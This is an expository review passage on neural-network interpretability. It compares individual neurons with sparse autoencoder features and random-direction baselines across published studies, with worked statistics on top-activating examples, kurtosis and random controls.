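The best-known human comparison in language models is from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of the researchers then scored 162 units, a mixture of neurons and learned features, without knowing which were which.

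The rater saw examples from across each unit's range of activations, so a neuron with a clear theme only in its strongest examples would not score well. The rater scored each unit out of 14, based partly on how confident they were in an interpretation and how well it fitted the examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't suggest what the neuron might represent.

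This gap is much larger than any in the vision studies, and it is in the same direction as Cunningham's explanation scores for Pythia-70M. The blinding rules out simple favouritism. However, as Colin and colleagues note, the result depends on a single rater. The model was also tiny, and training a small layer on varied text strongly favours packing many features into few neurons, so neurons in larger models could be easier to interpret.

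### The reply: earlier studies used the wrong neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. When tracing circuits, researchers usually compare sparse autoencoder features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are mixtures of neurons. Their finding that "neurons" needed very large circuits therefore came from testing these mixtures, not individual neurons.

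The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", and "The athletes that the managers like" with "do". The test used four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. For each pattern, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

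They measured behaviour by m, the gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb. A circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit active − m with nothing active) / (m of the full model − m with nothing active),

where inactive units stay at their average values. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour fully scores 1. The researchers also did the reverse, switching off the circuit and leaving everything else active. They call the result completeness, and there the ideal score is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the job.

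Switching to MLP activations greatly shrank the circuits, as described earlier, but they were still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. The rest of the gap came from how Arora and colleagues chose the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's importance by averaging its effect over several steps between two inputs, and it can be noisy in deep models. The researchers switched to RelP, which temporarily treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear and needs only one pass. They still tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

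With RelP, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller for the same quality. Neurons were also competitive in two Gemma 2 models, including against a wider autoencoder with about 65,000 features.

In a second task, the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Earlier work had traced these steps with learned features in a different model. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state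 capital, but for a different state. Adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of the 50 questions.

These are strong results for the neuron basis, but they mostly concern how few neurons a behaviour needs. Even a circuit of only 200 neurons can contain neurons that are hard to understand. The researchers chose the 23 neurons in the Dallas example, about 9 per cent of those the method found, because their descriptions made sense. They acknowledge that realistic circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

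Their notes on the agreement circuit describe both kinds of neuron. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, as the task requires. Another activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. Both responses relate to plurals, but nobody would guess one from the other.

The complaint about baselines also doesn't apply to most of the evidence in this section. Bricken's group rated MLP activations, as Arora and colleagues note, and Colin's group used neurons after their ReLU, yet in both studies the neurons were less interpretable than the learned directions. The autoencoders in the Llama comparison worked on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, so they weren't built from the same activations as the neurons that outperformed them. The two bodies of evidence are easiest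 to reconcile if language models compute with relatively few neurons at a time, but many of those neurons take part in several unrelated computations.

Arora and colleagues also make a practical argument for neurons. An autoencoder only approximates the activations it reconstructs, and what it misses goes into an error term that nobody can interpret. Neurons represent the activations exactly and need no extra training. Someone who finds learned directions easier to interpret might therefore still start with neurons when tracing a circuit, and use a learned dictionary only where the neurons are too mixed to understand.

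### Splitting a neuron into readable parts

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split individual neurons into parts. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text and never runs the model. It works on a neuron's weight vector w, which can be either a direction the neuron reads from the residual stream or the direction it writes back.

Multiplying w by the model's output matrix U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the neuron has one clear meaning, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to average, which gives the scores high kurtosis. To check this, Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in one language model, and 95 per cent in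 another.

ROTATE starts with w and searches for a nearby direction v with higher kurtosis, by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first part of the objective rewards extreme scores on a few tokens, and the rest penalises moving too far from the original neuron. λ sets the balance between them. After finding a direction, the method masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

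They tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In a second test, a language model was given a text that activated the neuron and had to choose the right channel description from five. As a baseline, they also split each neuron into the sparse autoencoder features closest to its weights. The table gives the better of two versions of this baseline.

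| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of descriptions that pass** | | | | |
| ROTATE channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| **Share of texts matched to the right description** | | | | |
| ROTATE channels | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
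| Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The channels also seem to work separately. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed the channel that best matched an input, the neuron's activation on that input fell towards zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. A single neuron can respond to several things through largely separate parts of its weights.

ROTATE supports the view that learned directions are the easiest to interpret. If the typical neuron had one clear meaning, splitting it into channels would gain little, and separate channels wouldn't control its response to different inputs. But ROTATE gives less support to using sparse autoencoders to find better directions, since it outperformed them without using any activations. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because ROTATE fitted its channels to each neuron, while the autoencoders had learned features for the residual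 stream as a whole.

The channels also differ in kind from the learned directions in the other studies. K-means centres and dictionary elements combine many neurons of one layer, whereas a channel is a direction in the residual stream that explains one part of what a single neuron reads or writes. The neuron's activation is only one number per token, so a researcher has to examine the neuron's input to find out which channel produced it.

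## Whether top-activating examples are enough to judge a direction

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images that activated each direction most strongly, whereas Bau and colleagues scored each direction over a whole dataset. This difference could explain much of their disagreement, because a random direction can have coherent top images for reasons that have little to do with what it represents.

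### Why a random direction's top images can look alike

A trained classifier tends to give images of the same class similar activations, so each class forms a cluster in activation space. Suppose there are ten classes of 1,000 images each, and we draw a direction v at random. Suppose also that the classes' average activations along v follow a standard normal distribution (standard deviation 1), while the activations along v within each class have a standard deviation of only 0.3.

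The highest of ten such averages is expected to be about 1.54 and the second highest about 1.00. The ten strongest images in the top class are its top 1 per cent, so their activations lie above roughly

1.54 + 2.33 × 0.3 = 2.24.

An image from the second class would have to lie about 4.1 standard deviations above its class average to get that high, and on average only about 0.02 of the class's 1,000 images would. The top ten would therefore almost always come from a single class, and anyone who saw them would conclude that v detects that class.

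The gap between the top two classes varies across random directions. It is at least 0.2 in about seven in ten of them, which is enough for the top class to supply about nine of the ten images. The table, which sets class averages at their expected values, shows that the clusters don't have to be tight either.

| Standard deviation within each class | Top-ten images from the top class | Top-ten images from the other nine |
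|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

The class label fits all ten of the strongest images, but it accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variance in v's activations, even with the tightest clusters. Most of the rest comes from differences among the other nine classes, which the top ten images don't show.

Szegedy and colleagues searched the MNIST test set, which is very similar to this example and has 10,000 images of ten digits. In their figure, the row for one random direction is almost all fives, another is almost all twos, and another is almost all twos and threes. They described the row of twos as showing a loop at the lower left, but "twos" would have described it just as well.

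Two of their four rows for single neurons are more varied. One mixes zeros, fives and sixes, which can share a round stroke at the bottom, and the other mixes fives, sixes and nines. Clusters of digits don't explain these rows as easily. Perhaps the neurons responded to strokes and the random directions to digits, but the other two neuron rows are mostly twos, and four rows of each kind are too few to tell.

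Top images can still provide some evidence about a direction. For example, a mixture of two neurons usually scored lower on Klindt and colleagues' similarity index than the better neuron of the pair. Someone who only checked whether a row of top images had a theme could miss this difference.

### The rotated head detector

Zhou and colleagues found a head detector in a rotated basis of AlexNet's conv5 layer. Its top image patches looked highly consistent, but its concept-overlap score over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best head-detecting neuron.

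A row of top examples contains only a handful of patches, while the concept-overlap score uses the strongest 0.5 per cent of positions. Conv5 has a 13 by 13 grid of positions for each image, so this is nearly one position per image on average. A direction could respond to heads at its strongest and to many other things just below that level.

However, a low overlap score doesn't show that this happened, because the score also drops if a direction finds only some of the heads or marks the area around them too loosely. Zhou and colleagues illustrated only five concepts this way, so the case shows that the two tests can disagree, but not how often.

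### The illusion in BERT

A direction's top examples can also depend on which dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the language model 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from the model's final layer and treated each coordinate as a neuron. (These coordinates belong to the residual stream, so the study says little about MLP neurons.)

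Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw, such as a shared topic or grammatical structure. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random direction, and others contained sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set was top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
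|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

The random sentences are the kind of control Shalizi had wanted for the 2013 images. They show that the annotators weren't just finding patterns everywhere. Top sentences have more in common than random ones, but this was about as true for random directions as for neurons. With so few sets, though, the study could have missed a difference between the two of up to about 20 percentage points.

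The patterns often changed from one collection to another. Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Its top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections described events and began with a date, and those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that random directions were just as prone to the illusion.

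They traced it partly to the geometry of the sentence vectors. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The top sentences for one direction can therefore come from a different cluster in each collection, much as the top images came from one class in the ten-class example.

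To test the role of clusters, they compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one. The difference is statistically significant and suggests that clusters contribute to the patterns. But 0.026 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, so it's weak support for their stronger conclusion that the patterns come mainly from clusters.

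Unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1 per cent of Quora sentences farthest from the others filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted after the researchers removed these sentences, so outliers can't fully explain it.

Some neurons did track the same thing in every collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. A steady trend would appear by chance about 1.7 per cent of the time in one collection and practically never in all four, yet 1.9 per cent of the neuron–word pairs they tested showed one in all four. These trends most often involved common words such as "can" and "is", which people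 would be unlikely to pick out as the theme of ten sentences.

The obvious remedy is to take top examples from several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for neurons that promote a particular next word, using the Pile, a large mixture of text sources. Each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of these sources, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text, and it leaves weaker activations for future work.

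### Scoring the full range of activations

Even with a varied dataset, top examples also can't show how often a concept appears without activating the direction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active on pets. The dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat but not on the other animals.

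| Explanation | Active images that fit it | Fitting images that are active | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The active images alone are not enough to choose between "pet" and "animal", but the overlap score distinguishes them because it also counts the animals that don't activate the neuron.

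Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a general check on scoring methods. They took a good explanation for a unit and added false labels at random until about twice as many inputs carried the label. A reliable score should then fall. They also tested how well each method separated right from wrong explanations for units with known roles, such as a classifier's output units, with a score of 1 for perfect separation.

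| Scoring method | Units whose score fell after adding false labels | Separation of right from wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Concept overlap (IoU) | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Share of top inputs that fit | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 60.3% | 0.66 |

These results are a reason to trust the 2017 rotation test, whose score passes the check, more than the 2013 inspection of top images. They are also a further reason to doubt the top-and-random explanation scores for Pythia-70M. When a concept is rare, a small random sample contains few of the false labels, so the top inputs largely determine the score.

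Computing a correlation over all inputs is expensive when people have to label them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Top Activations* that testing one explanation of one neuron on 50,000 images costs about $600. Random sampling would be cheaper but works badly for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 has a more than 80 per cent chance of including none of them.

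Rater mistakes make this worse. The study estimated that its paid raters were wrong about 23 per cent of the time. If three of them voted on every image and erred independently, they would wrongly label about 13 per cent of the images without the concept as having it. For the same rare concept, false labels would outnumber true ones by more than 100 to one.

The study used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, to reduce both problems. It showed raters more of the images that were likely to affect the correlation, then gave those images less weight to correct for choosing them more often. It also combined the raters' votes with SigLIP's own estimate of whether the concept was present. Together, these steps cut the cost by a factor of about 40.

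The researchers then tested five methods of explaining neurons on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The best method's explanations had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations, equivalent to about 4 per cent of the variance. That method was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activation. Methods that asked a language model to describe the top-activating images often described them too specifically.

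The scores are low partly because each explanation could name only one concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports automated scores for explanations that combine several concepts. With one method, the average for ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when explanations could use about four concepts instead of one. We would expect such a rise if many neurons respond to several things.

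Neither version tested random directions, although the method would work on them. As with GPT-4's explanations, a low score could also result from a poor explanation rather than an uninterpretable unit. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out the same difficulty in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*.

Correlation over the full range of activations can also put random directions at a disadvantage. If a direction's activations follow a normal distribution, its correlation with a concept found in one image in a thousand can't exceed about 0.11, even if the concept's images are exactly the ones that activate it most. A neuron that is active only on those images could score close to 1. The neuron's higher score reflects a real advantage if the direction's weaker activations matter; otherwise, it reflects a flaw in the test.

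### Do the highest activations matter most?

One defense of top-activating examples is that weaker activations are mostly noise. Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SuperActivators*, argue that only the tail of the distribution contains reliable concept signals. If so, a full-range score could underrate a useful direction by including activations that carry little information. But even if weak activations don't reliably indicate a concept, they could still affect the network's output.

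Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured that effect in a ResNet-50. They set one neuron's activation to zero at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then ranked the images by the neuron's original activation and calculated how much of its total absolute effect came from the top-ranked images.

| Images included, strongest first | Share of effect, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
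|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

These results give some support to both views. An image in the top 0.2 per cent of a neuron's activations has about eight times the effect of an average image, and about ten times in the last group of layers. But these images are so few that over 98 per cent of the neuron's total effect comes from the rest.

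Replacing activations with zero may exaggerate the importance of ordinary images. If a neuron usually has an activation of 2, setting it to zero disturbs the network even on images where its activation is typical. Using the neuron's average activation instead would disturb the network less on those images and would probably give the top images a larger share of the measured effect. The experiment also didn't include random directions, so it doesn't show whether weak activations matter more for them than for neurons.

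Weaker activations can also have a clear meaning. Oikarinen and Weng describe a ResNet-50 neuron, 136, that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Neuron 140 responds to birds across most of its activation range, though to different kinds at different levels. The top-activating images would give a reasonable idea of neuron 140 but would miss neuron 136's response to dog-like animals. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* accepts that extreme activations are a good approximation for many purposes, but also argues that they miss valuable information about a representation's behaviour.

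The range of activations examined can also change how neurons compare with learned directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on Gemma 3 4B gave little reason to replace neurons with transcoder features if only the strongest activations matter, but it favored the features for explaining all of a unit's activity.

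## What makes a fair random control

A random direction's activation is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution even if the quantities themselves are far from normal. If the neurons are inactive on most inputs, the random direction will therefore be less sparse than they are. If an interpretability score rewards rare, strong activations, random directions could score lower than neurons regardless of what the neurons represent.

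### What mixing does to sparse neurons

Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, measures the effect. Suppose a layer has n neurons with independent activations x₁, …, xₙ, all with variance σ² and excess kurtosis κ. The activation along a direction w is y = Σ wᵢxᵢ. The squared weights add up to one, so y also has variance σ².

The fourth cumulant of a quantity is its excess kurtosis times its squared variance. Cumulants of independent quantities add up, and multiplying a quantity by wᵢ multiplies its fourth cumulant by wᵢ⁴. The fourth cumulant of y is therefore κσ⁴ Σ wᵢ⁴, and dividing by σ⁴ gives

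excess kurtosis of y = κ Σ wᵢ⁴.

For a unit vector w, the sum of wᵢ⁴ over all n neurons is 1 if w is a single neuron and 1/m if w is an equal mixture of m neurons. If w is a random direction, each wᵢ⁴ averages 3/(n(n + 2)), so the sum averages 3/(n + 2).

If 256 neurons each have activation 1 on a fraction p = 0.01 of inputs and 0 on the rest, each neuron has an excess kurtosis of (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p)), or about 95. A random direction averages 95 × 3/258, or about 1.1.

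| | Single neuron | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 95 | 1.1 |
| Share of inputs with non-zero activation | 1% | 92% |
| Change when a neuron in the mixture switches on | 10 standard deviations | typically 0.6, and about 2 for the neuron with the largest weight |

Real neurons aren't independent. When many of them respond to the same class of image, a random direction keeps more of their structure, as in the ten-class example in the previous section.

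### An artefact or a property of the basis?

This effect can strongly distort correlation over all inputs, for the reason given in the previous section. It distorts the concept-overlap score much less, because that score uses separate thresholds so that neurons and random directions mark equal areas. The 2017 rotation test therefore already controlled for how often a direction is active.

Even with equal areas, mixing changes which inputs a direction marks. By a rough calculation for the layer above, whichever of the 256 neurons has the largest positive weight in a random direction would be on in only about a fifth of the inputs that the direction marks.

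If that neuron detected its concept perfectly, it would have an overlap score of 0.5, and the random direction would score about 0.07 for the same concept. A similar drop would lower the lamp detector's score in the earlier example from 0.10 to about 0.01, well below the cut-off of 0.04.

Sparse activity can't produce a high overlap score unless the inputs that activate a neuron have something in common. If each neuron were active on an arbitrary 1 per cent of inputs, neither the neurons nor the random directions would match any concept.

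Sparsity along the neuron axes is also a property of the basis, so a large drop in kurtosis after rotation shows that the neuron axes are special in the statistical sense described earlier. If the sparse features lay along other directions, those directions would have the higher kurtosis.

It is still unclear why the neurons are sparse. ReLU causes a little of the sparsity even without training. If a neuron's values before ReLU follow a normal distribution centred on zero, its output is zero half the time and has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. A random rotation of 256 such neurons would reduce the excess kurtosis to about 0.03. A fair set of controls has to separate this effect of the architecture from anything the network learned.

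### Giving random directions a cut-off

One control makes the random directions sparse too, by subtracting a constant from their activations and applying ReLU so that only the highest values stay above zero. This can easily make a direction sparser than the neurons. If its activations are normally distributed and the cut-off keeps the top 1 per cent, its excess kurtosis rises to about 450. This is higher than the neurons' 95 because the remaining activations also vary in strength.

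In the Pythia-70M experiment, the sparse autoencoder's features had an advantage because each had a learned bias, almost always negative, and a ReLU that removed weak activations. Cunningham therefore gave the random directions and the neurons a negative bias of proportional size and a ReLU, and separately removed the bias from the learned features. The random directions' combined top-and-random scores did not noticeably improve, and the learned features still scored higher without their bias.

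This is only weak evidence against sparsity being the whole explanation, because the cut-off probably had two opposing effects. It removed noise, which should make a direction easier to describe. However, Cunningham used only random fragments in which the direction's activation varied. With a cut-off, those fragments are more like the top fragments, which makes the two groups harder to distinguish with a simulator.

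Korznikov and colleagues ran a much larger version on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, they fixed the directions that the autoencoder reads at random values and trained only the activation threshold and the directions it writes. Each of its 73,728 units was thus a random direction with a threshold, and about 160 of them (0.2 per cent) were active at a time. A language model described 200 of these units and then judged, for each unit, whether each of 100 texts would activate it. Its accuracy was above 0.7 for roughly 30 per cent of the random units and averaged 0.90 for fully trained units, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

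So a sparse random direction in a trained model can sometimes be easy to describe, but most are much harder than learned ones. The score of 0.87 mentioned earlier came from a different baseline, in which the reading directions were trained without restriction. The writing directions started at random and could move as long as their cosine with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The 0.87 is therefore poor evidence that random directions are as interpretable as learned ones.

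### Matching the covariance

Random directions drawn uniformly from the sphere are isotropic, meaning that they favour no direction over another. They are a weak baseline because activations usually vary far more along some directions than others. The alternative is to draw each direction from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix as the activations and rescale it to length one. This favours the directions along which the activations vary most.

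Suppose that 6 of the 256 neurons in the earlier example have ten times the standard deviation of the others, with everything else unchanged.

| Random directions | Average variance (ordinary neuron = 1) | Average excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 3.3 | about 16 |
| Covariance-matched | about 66 | about 35 |

The matched directions are harder to beat because each is effectively a mixture of six neurons. They are also less neutral, because the high variance in this example lies along neuron axes, which makes them lean towards particular neurons. Using them as the control therefore hides some of the difference it should help to measure.

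Daniel (2024) found that the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. The experiment pushed the activations of GPT-2 small along various directions and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. For each matched direction, Daniel drew two vectors from a normal distribution with the activations' mean and covariance and subtracted one from the other. (An earlier method had subtracted the model's current activation instead, so part of its effect came from weakening that activation.)

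Matched directions changed the predictions much more than isotropic ones. Directions from sparse autoencoders also had more effect than isotropic ones, but whether they had more effect than matched ones depended on the autoencoder's type and sparsity. With only the isotropic baseline, all the autoencoders would have seemed to have found unusually influential directions.

That experiment measured influence on the output. On a test closer to interpretability, matching didn't reliably give a stronger baseline. Korznikov and colleagues measured how accurately the single best unit in an autoencoder identified a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Random isotropic reading directions did better than random matched ones in three of four comparisons on Gemma 2 2B. In layer 19, for example, one type of autoencoder scored 0.722 with isotropic directions, 0.638 with matched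 ones and 0.806 when fully trained. Perhaps the matched directions are concentrated in the same high-variance part of the space, so a large set of them picks up less varied information.

A full rotation can't use matched directions, because its axes are perpendicular and together cover the whole space. If some axes are closer to the high-variance directions, others have to be further from them. A matched version of the 2017 test would need to draw each direction separately and compare the proportion that match a concept.

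### Repeated draws and random concepts

Repeating the random draw shows how much a result depends on luck. Zhou and colleagues applied ten rotations to each of two networks, which gave 2,560 random directions per network. If a rotated layer had about ten detectors on average, the number would typically vary by about three from one rotation to the next, and ten repeats would estimate the average to within about one. But repetition doesn't correct a weak baseline, because more isotropic draws only measure the isotropic baseline more precisely.

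Luck also matters when researchers report the best of many directions, as in Kearney's search for known concepts. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, dealt with this by randomising the concepts and leaving the directions alone. They reduced each coordinate of a language model's residual stream to its sign, and measured how well that sign separated about 50 words for a concept, such as animals or emotions, from the rest of the vocabulary:

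score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2,

where p is the share of the concept's words with a positive sign and q is the share for all other words.

An uninformative coordinate scores close to 0.5, but the best of thousands scores higher by chance. With 50 random words, p has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Among 2,560 coordinates, the largest deviation would be about 3.5 standard deviations, which gives a score of around 0.63. Nalagatla and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 50 words for each of four models and found that the 95th percentile of the best scores was between 0.63 and 0.65. For real concepts, the best coordinate's score averaged between 0.85 and 0.88.

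Heavy tails can't explain this result, because the signs discard the size of the activations and the random word sets leave each coordinate's distribution unchanged. However, these figures are for coordinates compared with chance, not with rotated axes. One can read signs along any direction, so a random rotation would be easy to add.

### Neurons in untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one but has learned nothing. Each of its neurons has random input weights, so it is a random direction in the layer below, followed by a nonlinearity. Rotating an untrained layer should make it less interpretable too if the nonlinearity alone gives neurons their advantage, but should make little difference if the advantage comes from learning.

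Zhou and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they dissected, but they ran their rotation tests on trained ones. Their snapshots of a network during training provide some indirect evidence. Detectors for objects and parts mostly appeared after thousands of iterations, although one neuron already detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446. Two others first detected roads and later cars and aeroplanes. ReLU acts from the first iteration, so it isn't enough on its own to produce object detectors.

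Training alone doesn't seem to make neurons more interpretable than random directions either, since Godfrey and colleagues found that rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units in trained layers without a final ReLU. Most likely, the nonlinearity distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, and training then aligns some of them with concepts. Rotating an untrained layer would still be worthwhile, because the architecture alone might give neurons a small advantage on simple concepts such as colours and textures.

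Nalagatla and colleagues repeated their sign test on untrained language models. The best coordinates scored only 0.60 to 0.68, close to the level for random sets of words. At most 11 of the 175 concepts reached the detection threshold of 0.75, compared with nearly all in the trained models. But in an untrained model, "cat" and "dog" have unrelated random vectors, so no direction should represent animals in general. The result therefore shows that the concepts come from training, but not that training favours the coordinates over other directions.

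### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An untrained model represents different words differently, even though it can't group them by meaning, and that can be enough for a high interpretability score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained models with four altered versions.

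| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Fully randomised | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings |
| Partly randomised | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | trained |
| Control | trained | new random vector each time a token occurs |

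A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. Chen's criticism of fuzzing might apply here, but a similar task without marked tokens gave similar results.

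The control, in which tokens have no consistent embedding, suggests that the high scores come from consistent token embeddings. In the randomised models, a token has the same embedding every time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "trainers" or "papers" even though the model has learned nothing about either word.

This structure can survive random weights. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same sparse features along new directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random ReLU network can make its input sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

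They found a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Their measure was entropy,

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. With natural logarithms, H is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and about 2.1 for a feature that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. In the largest trained model, some features had both high entropy and high interpretability scores, which suggests that they tracked a meaning shared by several words.

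Heap and colleagues tested learned directions, so their result doesn't show that untrained neurons are interpretable. An autoencoder searches for the directions that separate the tokens. An untrained neuron mixes those directions at random, so it should usually be hard to describe, just as a random mixture of sparse neurons is.

A neuron that responds to one word may only be passing on information from the input, so a good description of it isn't evidence that the network learned anything. Comparing neurons with random directions in the same network partly controls for this, because both receive the same words. The comparison can show that neurons separate the words more cleanly, but testing whether training is the reason requires an untrained network.

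### Replies and later checks

Heap and colleagues first released their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title emphasizes the metrics, and they leave open whether autoencoders capture something extra from trained models. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers had accepted the results as valid but thought the automated scoring pipeline partly explained them.

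Other scores are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. He checked how much each score changed when only the random seed changed, whether it tracked the ground truth on synthetic data, and whether it could distinguish stages of training. Two of the scores failed more than one check, and Chanin recommends against using them.

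Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a measure that does separate trained from random models. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, starting from different random weights, and checked whether each feature reappeared in the other runs. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, which is practically impossible by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer.

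When the same procedure was applied to an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features could still get high scores for their descriptions. A feature can therefore be easy to describe without being reproducible, so a random control that tests only how easily features can be described can miss what training contributes.

Together, the unstable features in the trained model occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. But each run divided that part along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data by placing 20 features in a two-dimensional subspace. The autoencoders found the subspace but could not consistently recover the individual features. In such a region, only the subspace is reproducible, not the individual directions in it. Szegedy and colleagues proposed something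 close to this for whole layers in 2013.

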